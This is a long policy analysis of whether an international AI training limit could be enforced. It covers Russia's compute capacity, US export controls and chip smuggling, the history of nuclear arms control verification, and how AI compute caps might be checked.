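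Russia has acquired better chips since then. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. On the generous assumption that every server held eight H100 chips and they all worked as one cluster, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But the same cluster would need about four and a half years to reach around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI estimated the largest training runs of 2025 used.

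Russia has mostly tried to promote AI at home. A 2020 law lets companies test new technology, such as driverless cars, with exemptions from ordinary rules. A 2021 code of ethics is voluntary. At the end of 2025, Russia had no general law limiting the development of frontier models.

Russia's votes at the United Nations are more discouraging. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it with Belarus, India and Mali, while China abstained. A year later 159 countries supported a resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea opposed it. Russia says that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the subject belongs in a separate forum in Geneva. That forum works by consensus, so Russia can block any result there. Because neither resolution was binding, Russia's opposition is a fairly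 clear sign of reluctance.

In 2024, Russia joined the consensus behind two nonbinding General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. Russia therefore seems willing to discuss safe AI as long as the subject is not military and the text is not enforceable.

### Whether a Russian refusal would matter

Russia's refusal to join would hardly affect a treaty that limited only training runs near today's frontier, because Russia could not carry out such a run soon. The United States and China could leave Russia off the list of countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so that Russia could not block it.

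MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that the Russian company Yandex could reach in about two months with its 2021 machine alone. The lower the limit, the more countries can break it, so a ban this strict would need Russia's participation or a reliable way to deny Russia chips.

Russia could undermine an agreement without building a frontier laboratory. It has plenty of land and gas for data centres and could rent space to a company that wanted to escape the rules elsewhere. It could steal a finished model or use one with open weights. It could also veto sanctions at the UN Security Council, which is a good reason for an AI treaty to have penalties that members can apply without the Council's approval.

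Whether Russia can be bound depends mostly on chips. Russia makes no AI chips comparable to those of Nvidia or Huawei, so the United States and China could together keep it from assembling a large cluster. China would have to police its own exporters, and it has so far shown little interest in enforcing Western sanctions on Russia. It might be more willing if a Russian data centre threatened a treaty that also protected China.

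Russia's record of breaking arms control agreements is a separate reason for doubt, though in November Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration on nuclear weapons.

### Chips as a limit without consent

The United States already limits Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the first limits.

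US export controls can cover chips made abroad. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with American equipment and software, and Washington claims authority over products made this way. Few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them, so a handful of governments can restrict the supply.

BIS measures a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

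In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its rules on selling some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials judge licence applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the newer B200 doesn't, because its TPP is about 36,000. In late November, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

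Unlike a treaty, export controls work even if China opposes them, though they do much less. Limiting chips reduces the training and experiments Chinese developers can run, but it cannot make them test a model or report an accident. A developer short of chips may even have fewer to spare for safety research.

### Data centres in third countries

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which had bought the chips legally from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress estimated that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

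On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this route. It applies to companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- An exporter needs a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give those companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips.
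- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements.
- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.
- A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to get a licence. Otherwise it may lose access to future chips.

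The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or videos. It took effect on 19 November, so existing data centres have until about 17 February 2027.

With 750 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a developer would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore allows small projects but makes it hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of several sites. It would struggle to combine them for one large run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve customers.

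If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, Chinese developers would keep three quarters of their computing power even if the rule removed all of the rented capacity. They would need to increase what remained by a third to make up the loss.

The rule also depends on American officials' willingness to enforce it. BIS issued the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department. Head Topics reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters that nobody wants to "insult China just before you get there". China's commerce ministry still protested and threatened countermeasures.

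China has shown that it can bargain over US export controls. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended some of its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. BIS then suspended the change for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China put off new controls on rare earths (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The United States can therefore impose export controls without China's consent, but China can retaliate with controls of its own.

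The November rule also formally cancelled the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The framework had included a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The United States now focuses more on where chips go than on where finished models go.

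### Smuggling and the courts

Some chips reach China illegally. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors called it the first conviction in a case about diverting AI chips. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy roughly 5,300 chips, or seven times the threshold in the new rule.

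Another indictment describes people using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummy machines, so that the real ones could go to China unnoticed (Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026)). An inspector who checked only the labels would have thought the servers had not moved. A treaty's inspectors would face the same trick, so they would need a better way to identify chips than labels.

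Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes the largest alleged case, the suspected smuggling of Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China through intermediaries. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation costs very roughly $300,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, or some 67,000 chips. The number would be lower for newer servers, which cost more. The courts have not established that all of these servers reached China.

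Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. That range is too wide to support confident claims that the controls have worked or failed.

A former OpenAI researcher cited by Business Standard said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. No official finding supports this so far. Even if it is true, the companies may have rented the chips abroad before the new rule rather than smuggled them.

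Export controls on chips can be worthwhile even if some chips are smuggled. Smugglers charge more, deliver late and cannot offer the manufacturer's support, so a developer that depends on them will find it hard to plan a cluster of 100,000 chips. Countries that host data centres can also help. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has promised to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help enforce American rules and might later help check compliance with an international limit.

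### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

The most serious objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Asia Times describes this as the consensus among Chinese commentators. Nvidia has long argued that the United States gains more if Chinese developers keep using American chips. If they are right, the controls will delay China by a few years and then leave Washington with less influence than before.

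China's recent behaviour fits this fairly well. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 "as they try to build out their own chip stack". The Financial Times also reported that in September 2025 the CAC told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing's refusal of chips it is allowed to buy implies that it sees dependence on a rival as a greater risk than going without them.

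Beijing had already set ambitious targets for making its own chips in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, seven years before the American controls. The controls changed the incentives of private companies. Alibaba or DeepSeek had little reason to struggle with a worse Chinese chip while they could buy Nvidia's. Now their purchases from Huawei help pay for improvements to its chips.

China's demand for rented Nvidia chips suggests that its own are not yet good or plentiful enough. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his own government's policy. Controls on chipmaking equipment also hinder China's self-sufficiency. The Dutch company ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April, would restrict equipment sales further. Chip controls alone would give Huawei a protected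 market, but equipment controls make it harder for Huawei to supply that market.

The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. If China is becoming self-sufficient in chips anyway, that offer will be worth less each year as Huawei improves. The risk is that China could later leave the agreement and keep the chips. In an interview before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He mentioned no conditions on how China would use them.

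## How nuclear arms control was verified and where it failed

Offering China better chips in return for inspections makes sense only if inspectors could catch a hostile government that cheated. Most experience with such inspections comes from nuclear arms control. For half a century, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that other countries' uranium and plutonium don't end up in bombs.

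*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, while weaker, earlier systems missed several secret programmes. That is encouraging, but few governments are known to have seriously tried to cheat the strong systems, so their clean record is weaker evidence that they work than it seems.

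### Satellites

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on their nuclear arsenals, the SALT I agreements, in Moscow in May 1972. The agreements froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Less than three weeks before the signing, Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Moscow refused to admit inspectors because it feared espionage, so each side relied on *national technical means*, meaning its own satellites, radars and other sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the weapons the agreements covered, for example by stretching nets over them.

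This method determined what the agreements could limit. Satellite images can show silos and submarine launch tubes, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and both countries kept fitting more warheads to each missile without violating the agreement.

Satellites did catch one clear violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, required new early-warning radars to be built along the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not help defend its interior. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore down the radar, which had never operated.

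### Monitors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first of these treaties to let each side inspect the other's missile bases. Inspectors watched the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles.

During the talks, the United States had demanded the right to inspect any site at short notice. When the Soviet Union began to accept the idea, the United States backed away from the demand because American agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors arriving unannounced. The final treaty allowed visits only to declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies.

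A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty permitted. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the United States permanently stationed up to 30 people outside the factory fence. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the Americans could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it, but they never entered the factory. Soviet monitors did the same job outside a rocket plant in Utah.

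A total ban on a type of missile is easier to verify than a cap, because finding a single missile proves a violation. Under a cap, inspectors must also determine whether the total exceeds the limit.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. Russia developed the missile that violated the treaty after inspections had ended, so its discovery was a success for American intelligence and is little evidence of how well inspections work.

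### Declarations and counted inspections

Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and each checked a sample of the other's. Even a dishonest list was useful, because it gave a number for each base and a single visit could expose a false one. If a country had declared only a national total, inspectors would have had to visit nearly every base to disprove it.

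Mobile missiles needed extra rules because they could leave their bases. After an exercise that dispersed the missiles, inspectors could choose up to 40% of the bases involved and check that the missiles had returned or were accounted for, according to an official analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the treaty counted every warhead on deployed missiles but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry many more, so the true totals could be higher than 1,550.

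New START counted actual warheads, whereas START I had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* calls this change the more significant improvement in the new treaty. Each missile and bomber also got a permanent identifying mark, and each country had to tell the other when it moved one. The United States and Russia had exchanged more than 2,300 such notifications by 2012, and each had used all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

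Inspections fell from 28 a year under START I to 18 under the New START treaty, and the permanent monitors left Votkinsk. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that the treaty greatly weakened START I's checks just as smaller arsenals were making each hidden warhead more valuable. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Russia had only 35 sites to inspect, while START I had covered 70 in four countries, so annual inspections per site rose from 0.4 to 0.51. Ten of the 18 were "Type One" inspections of operational bases, each of which covered what had taken two inspections under START I. The other eight, called "Type Two", covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

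Ten visits may sound too few to police an arsenal, but random choice makes them powerful. Suppose Russia had 500 deployed missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on 50 of them. That would give it 150 extra warheads, about a tenth of the limit. If inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random, the chance that they would find at least one overloaded missile is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The chance of detection rises to 88% over two years. Smaller violations are harder to find. If only five missiles are overloaded, the yearly chance of detection is about 10%, but 15 extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each.

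### One New START inspection

In August 2011, ten Russian inspectors visited the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, on 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* set out what happens on such a visit to a base with missiles in silos:

1. The inspectors land at an agreed airport. Within four hours, their leader tells the hosts in writing which base they want to see.
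2. Within one hour, the base has to freeze. Nobody may take away a missile, or a closed vehicle big enough to hide one. Nobody may open a silo or start adding or removing warheads.
3. The hosts bring the inspectors to the base and say how many warheads each missile there carries. The inspectors pick one missile.
4. At the silo, a satellite navigation receiver confirms that this is the one they chose. Both sides tested the receiver at the airport, and the inspectors sealed it in a box for the journey.
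5. The inspectors watch from about 50 metres away as the hosts open the silo and remove the front section of the missile, which holds the warheads. They follow it to a room that they have already searched.
6. The hosts put covers over the warheads out of sight, while the inspectors guard or seal the exits.
7. Each inspector may look at the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away, and counts them.
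8. Both team leaders sign a report. If they disagree about something, they write that down and leave it to diplomats.

Sometimes the front section also carries objects that the hosts say are not nuclear, such as decoys. The hosts can prove this with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons. They first measure the natural background at least 50 metres away. If the average background count is *b*, an object passes when its own average count is no higher than

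*b* + 4√*b*

With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, here 10, so a harmless object would fail by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Nobody points the detector at a real warhead, because the warhead's radiation might reveal its design.

The host country chooses where the inspectors stand and may cover the warheads, so the inspectors learn how many warheads the missile carries and very little else. States required rules this detailed before they would let a rival's officers near their most secret weapons.

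### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA inspects countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. These countries promised never to get them, but they may run reactors and even enrich uranium for fuel, and the same enrichment machines can make material for bombs. So each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA audits the declared material. Inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits.

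The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. It sets the usual time between inspections by how fast a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it to weapon parts | Usual inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
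| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

Inspectors check a sample of the material, and for the most sensitive kinds they aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and a state wants to remove 8 kg. If it emptied four cans, inspectors would need to check about 175 at random to have a 90% chance of finding one of them, but a quick weighing of each would be enough. If it instead took 100 grams from each of 80 cans, a rough check would miss the loss, but precise measurements of just 11 random cans would give the same 90% chance. Inspectors therefore check many containers quickly and a few very carefully.

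Book-keeping works less well in large factories where the material flows as a liquid or powder. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so book-keeping alone could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. According to Baker, critics say the significant quantities are two to eight times too high.

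### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a state needs, after it starts cheating, to obtain what the agreement denies it. Inspections are useful only if other governments can stop the cheating before then, so the interval between visits, plus the time needed to confirm the result and respond, has to be shorter than the breakout time.

By that standard, a monthly visit is too slow for a state that already has plutonium metal and could make weapon parts in about ten days. Cameras help, but keeping the state further from a weapon is safer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by limiting equipment. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes around 5,400 *separative work units*, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal left Iran about 5,000 centrifuges that each did roughly one unit a year, so making that quantity would have taken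 a little over a year. The deal also capped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, because starting with partly enriched uranium is much quicker.

The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found Iran to be complying, and Iran later stopped observing its limits. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA knew this because its inspectors had measured the material. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and for months afterwards inspectors could not check what had happened to the stockpile.

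### Secret sites

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant that the IAEA was safeguarding in this way. States that wanted a bomb built undeclared plants instead. The original safeguards agreements gave inspectors little power to look for these, partly because negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find them.

After the IAEA failed to notice Iraq's programme, its members agreed in 1997 on an Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to adopt. It lets inspectors visit nearly any location, usually with a day's notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. But inspectors still need to know where to go, and in North Korea, Syria and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies led them to the secret sites. A government that shares such a tip may have its own motives, so the inspectors' findings are useful even when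 an intelligence agency found the site first.

Searching a whole country also takes a long time. In 2021, 132 states had both kinds of agreement, and the IAEA had not yet concluded whether 60 of them were free of undeclared nuclear activity. Most of those 60 were probably not hiding anything.

### Five compliance cases

| Case | Rule | Hidden activity | How and when others found out | What followed |
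|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | NPT: no nuclear weapons, and IAEA checks on all nuclear material | Uranium enrichment and work on a bomb | Inspectors with special UN powers uncovered it in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the IAEA gained wider powers |
| North Korea | NPT, with IAEA checks from 1992 | More plutonium than it had declared, and later uranium enrichment | IAEA samples contradicted its declaration in 1992; the US accused it of secret enrichment in 2002 | A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production; it left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
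| Soviet biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention of 1972: a total ban without inspections | A very large weapons programme | A defector described it in 1989; Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 | A few years of mutual visits, then deadlock; no penalty |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | INF Treaty: no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Development and tests of a banned cruise missile | American intelligence followed the tests; Washington accused Russia in 2014 | Russia denied it and kept the missile; the US left the treaty in 2019 |
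| South Africa | NPT, which it joined in 1991 | Six bombs, built and dismantled before it joined | President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993 | The IAEA checked the remaining material and found no sign of a hidden stock |

Iraq did part of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had no right to enter buildings Iraq had not declared. The opposite mistake, believing in a nuclear programme that did not exist, did more damage in 2003. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived programme, but the United States and Britain invaded, partly because they trusted their own intelligence.

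North Korea's government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so the ratio of the two shows when someone last purified it. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over several years. Inspectors asked to see two waste sites that might have shown whether the government's account was true, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. Other governments had this warning 14 years before North Korea's first bomb test.

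South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Verifying this was difficult in a different way, because inspectors had to establish that it had not kept any bomb material. They used the daily records of its enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared that with the amount they found. This worked because South Africa opened its records and let inspectors go where they asked, whereas a government that wanted to keep a bomb would have destroyed those records.

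According to Baker's reading of official American statements, the United States took about five years from the start of the 9M729 missile's development to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty. That was slow, but Russia had not yet finished testing the missile. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

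### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack anyway. Cheap biological weapons were also more useful to poor countries than to the United States, so it had good reason to discourage others from developing them.

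By making the announcement first, the United States helped to get the Soviet Union to sign a treaty. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in 1971, and the two superpowers and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention the next year.

It did not get the Soviet Union to comply. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that assumption.

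Western governments had clues about the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not demand an inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the programme's exposure to defectors and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had no formal process for inspections. The United States later rejected a proposal to add one because it worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

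Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still looks sensible. The United States could do without them, and its nuclear weapons protected it when the Soviet Union cheated. But a country that gave up a weapon with no substitute, relying on a treaty without inspections, would have been in real danger.

### Detection and enforcement

Detection has often worked. Baker cites a Harvard count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT, and none got a bomb before leaving it. A worldwide network of sensors, built for a test ban that has never taken effect, picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Some violations may have gone undetected, although a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reasons to let others know about it.

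Inspectors also seem to have kept the secrets they saw. The IAEA once reported that since 1970 there had been no substantiated leak of the confidential information it collects, and that no inspected government had complained of a leak. The IAEA was reporting on itself, but a government that had lost valuable secrets would have had good reason to complain.

Enforcement was weaker than verification. The NPT sets no penalty for breaking it. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a response, and any country in the NPT can leave with three months' notice. North Korea's neighbours feared a war more than its bomb. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty led to the treaty's end, which did little to punish Russia because it wanted the banned missiles.

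Inspectors also did not stop governments from using force unilaterally. In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA concluded years later had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Iraq in 1991 is the clearest case of successful enforcement in the table, but it required Iraq's defeat in a war that had begun over something else.

A high chance of detection deters a government only if it expects to lose something when caught. The United States and the Soviet Union each mainly expected to lose the other's restraint. That threat was substantial because both could build hundreds of missiles, and neither needed a court or the Security Council to respond. The same threat is much less useful against a small state like North Korea, because the United States would gain nothing by building more bombs in response.

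### Whether treaties restrained anything

A common objection is that arms control only stops countries from doing what they no longer want to do. New START gives this some support. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia already met both limits when the treaty took effect, with 1,537 warheads and 521 missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. It had to remove only 65 launchers and bombers to meet the third limit. The United States had to cut more, since it had 1,800 deployed warheads and 882 deployed missiles and bombers.

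The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification of its own, and its limit applied for a single day. American intelligence still expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal was too expensive.

The INF Treaty is strong evidence against the objection. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20 only in 1976, and the United States had sent its own new missiles to Europe in 1983 after fierce protests there. Both countries destroyed these modern, expensive weapons. Russia later wanted such missiles again, and Vladimir Putin complained about the ban in 2007. While the treaty lasted, Russia built its new missile in secret and in small numbers, which would have been unnecessary if the treaty had restrained nothing.

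Governments give up weapons more easily when the weapons are old or expensive, but this doesn't count against arms control. They sign when they value the other side's restraint more than the weapons they are giving up, and a treaty can hold them to the agreement, at least for a while, after they change their minds. But no nuclear treaty has made a great power give up a weapon that it believed would win a war outright. Some people describe advanced AI as such a weapon, so the nuclear record offers little direct evidence about an agreement on it.

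### The end of New START

The United States and Russia stopped their New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, and that November it postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach. Putin announced in February that Russia was "suspending" the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) says the announcement merely confirmed what Russia was already doing.

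Russia broke New START openly by refusing inspections, though nobody had caught it hiding missiles. The US State Department called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), but the treaty had no court to rule on the claim. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing visas to Russian inspectors, which was fair but left both sides knowing less about each other's forces. American officials also offered to discuss a successor treaty without preconditions, and Russia reportedly declined in December 2023, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

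Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* records that Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022. Russia stopped sending updates after the suspension, and the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said the United States could not certify Russia's compliance. American satellites could still see silos and submarines, much as in 1972, but no inspector could open a missile to count its warheads.

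New START expired in February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to let inspectors back in. No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Treaties had limited them since 1972, apart from some gaps between agreements.

### China and the Shenzhen declaration

Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Beijing says the United States and Russia must make large cuts first, because each has more than 5,000 warheads while China has a little over 600, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

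China's position is convenient but not unreasonable. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would hardly affect it for years. A limit near its present number would leave it permanently weaker than its rivals unless they cut their own forces by about 90%. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, since an enemy that learned where every missile was might hope to destroy them all at once. The Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit its long-range missiles only when it had roughly as many as the United States.

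Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration gives no numbers for reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). It also provides no monitoring. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

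The meeting produced two modest proposals from Xi, regular high-level exchanges and a channel for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. His foreign minister said that officials would keep working together. Neither proposal would reveal how many warheads any country has, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I.

The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has preceded both success and failure in arms control. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in Geneva in 1985, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors and factory monitors. The leaders of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including Russia and China, repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by the end of that summer it had closed its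 missile bases to American inspectors.

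## Whether limits on AI could be verified

Arms inspectors count warheads at missile bases and weigh plutonium at nuclear plants. Inspections under an AI agreement would depend on its rules, which might cap training compute, ban certain kinds of training, or require developers to test models for safety. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders should be able to confirm how developers train a system, what it can do, and whether they have tested it properly.

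### What inspectors would check

A cap on training compute is the simplest rule to check, because inspectors only have to establish how many operations a training run used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training illegal above a fixed threshold. MIRI's draft sets the lowest threshold, at 10^24 FLOP. Another sets it at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27.

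A ban on certain kinds of training is harder to verify, because inspectors have to look at what went into the model. If a treaty limited training on text written by AI, inspectors could run detection software over the training data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests. But such software makes many mistakes, and negotiators would struggle to define which improvements to the data they wanted to forbid.

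Under a testing rule, inspectors have to confirm that a model passed its tests and that the developer is running the same model. Trying out a public chatbot isn't enough to confirm this. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a safer model. Public testing would also miss a model that an army or a laboratory kept for itself.

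Baker and colleagues find that these rules require similar checks. Inspectors must first identify which models, data and code a country has used on its large computers, and can then test them for whatever the treaty forbids. This means confirming that declared work is as described and that no undeclared work is taking place at known or hidden data centres. A cheating government will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even perfect records from declared sites provide little assurance if nobody looks for secret ones.

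Some promises hardly depend on large computers. One example is the reported understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A program that picks targets may need only a few chips, so counting chips would not show whether an officer had approved its choices.

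### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

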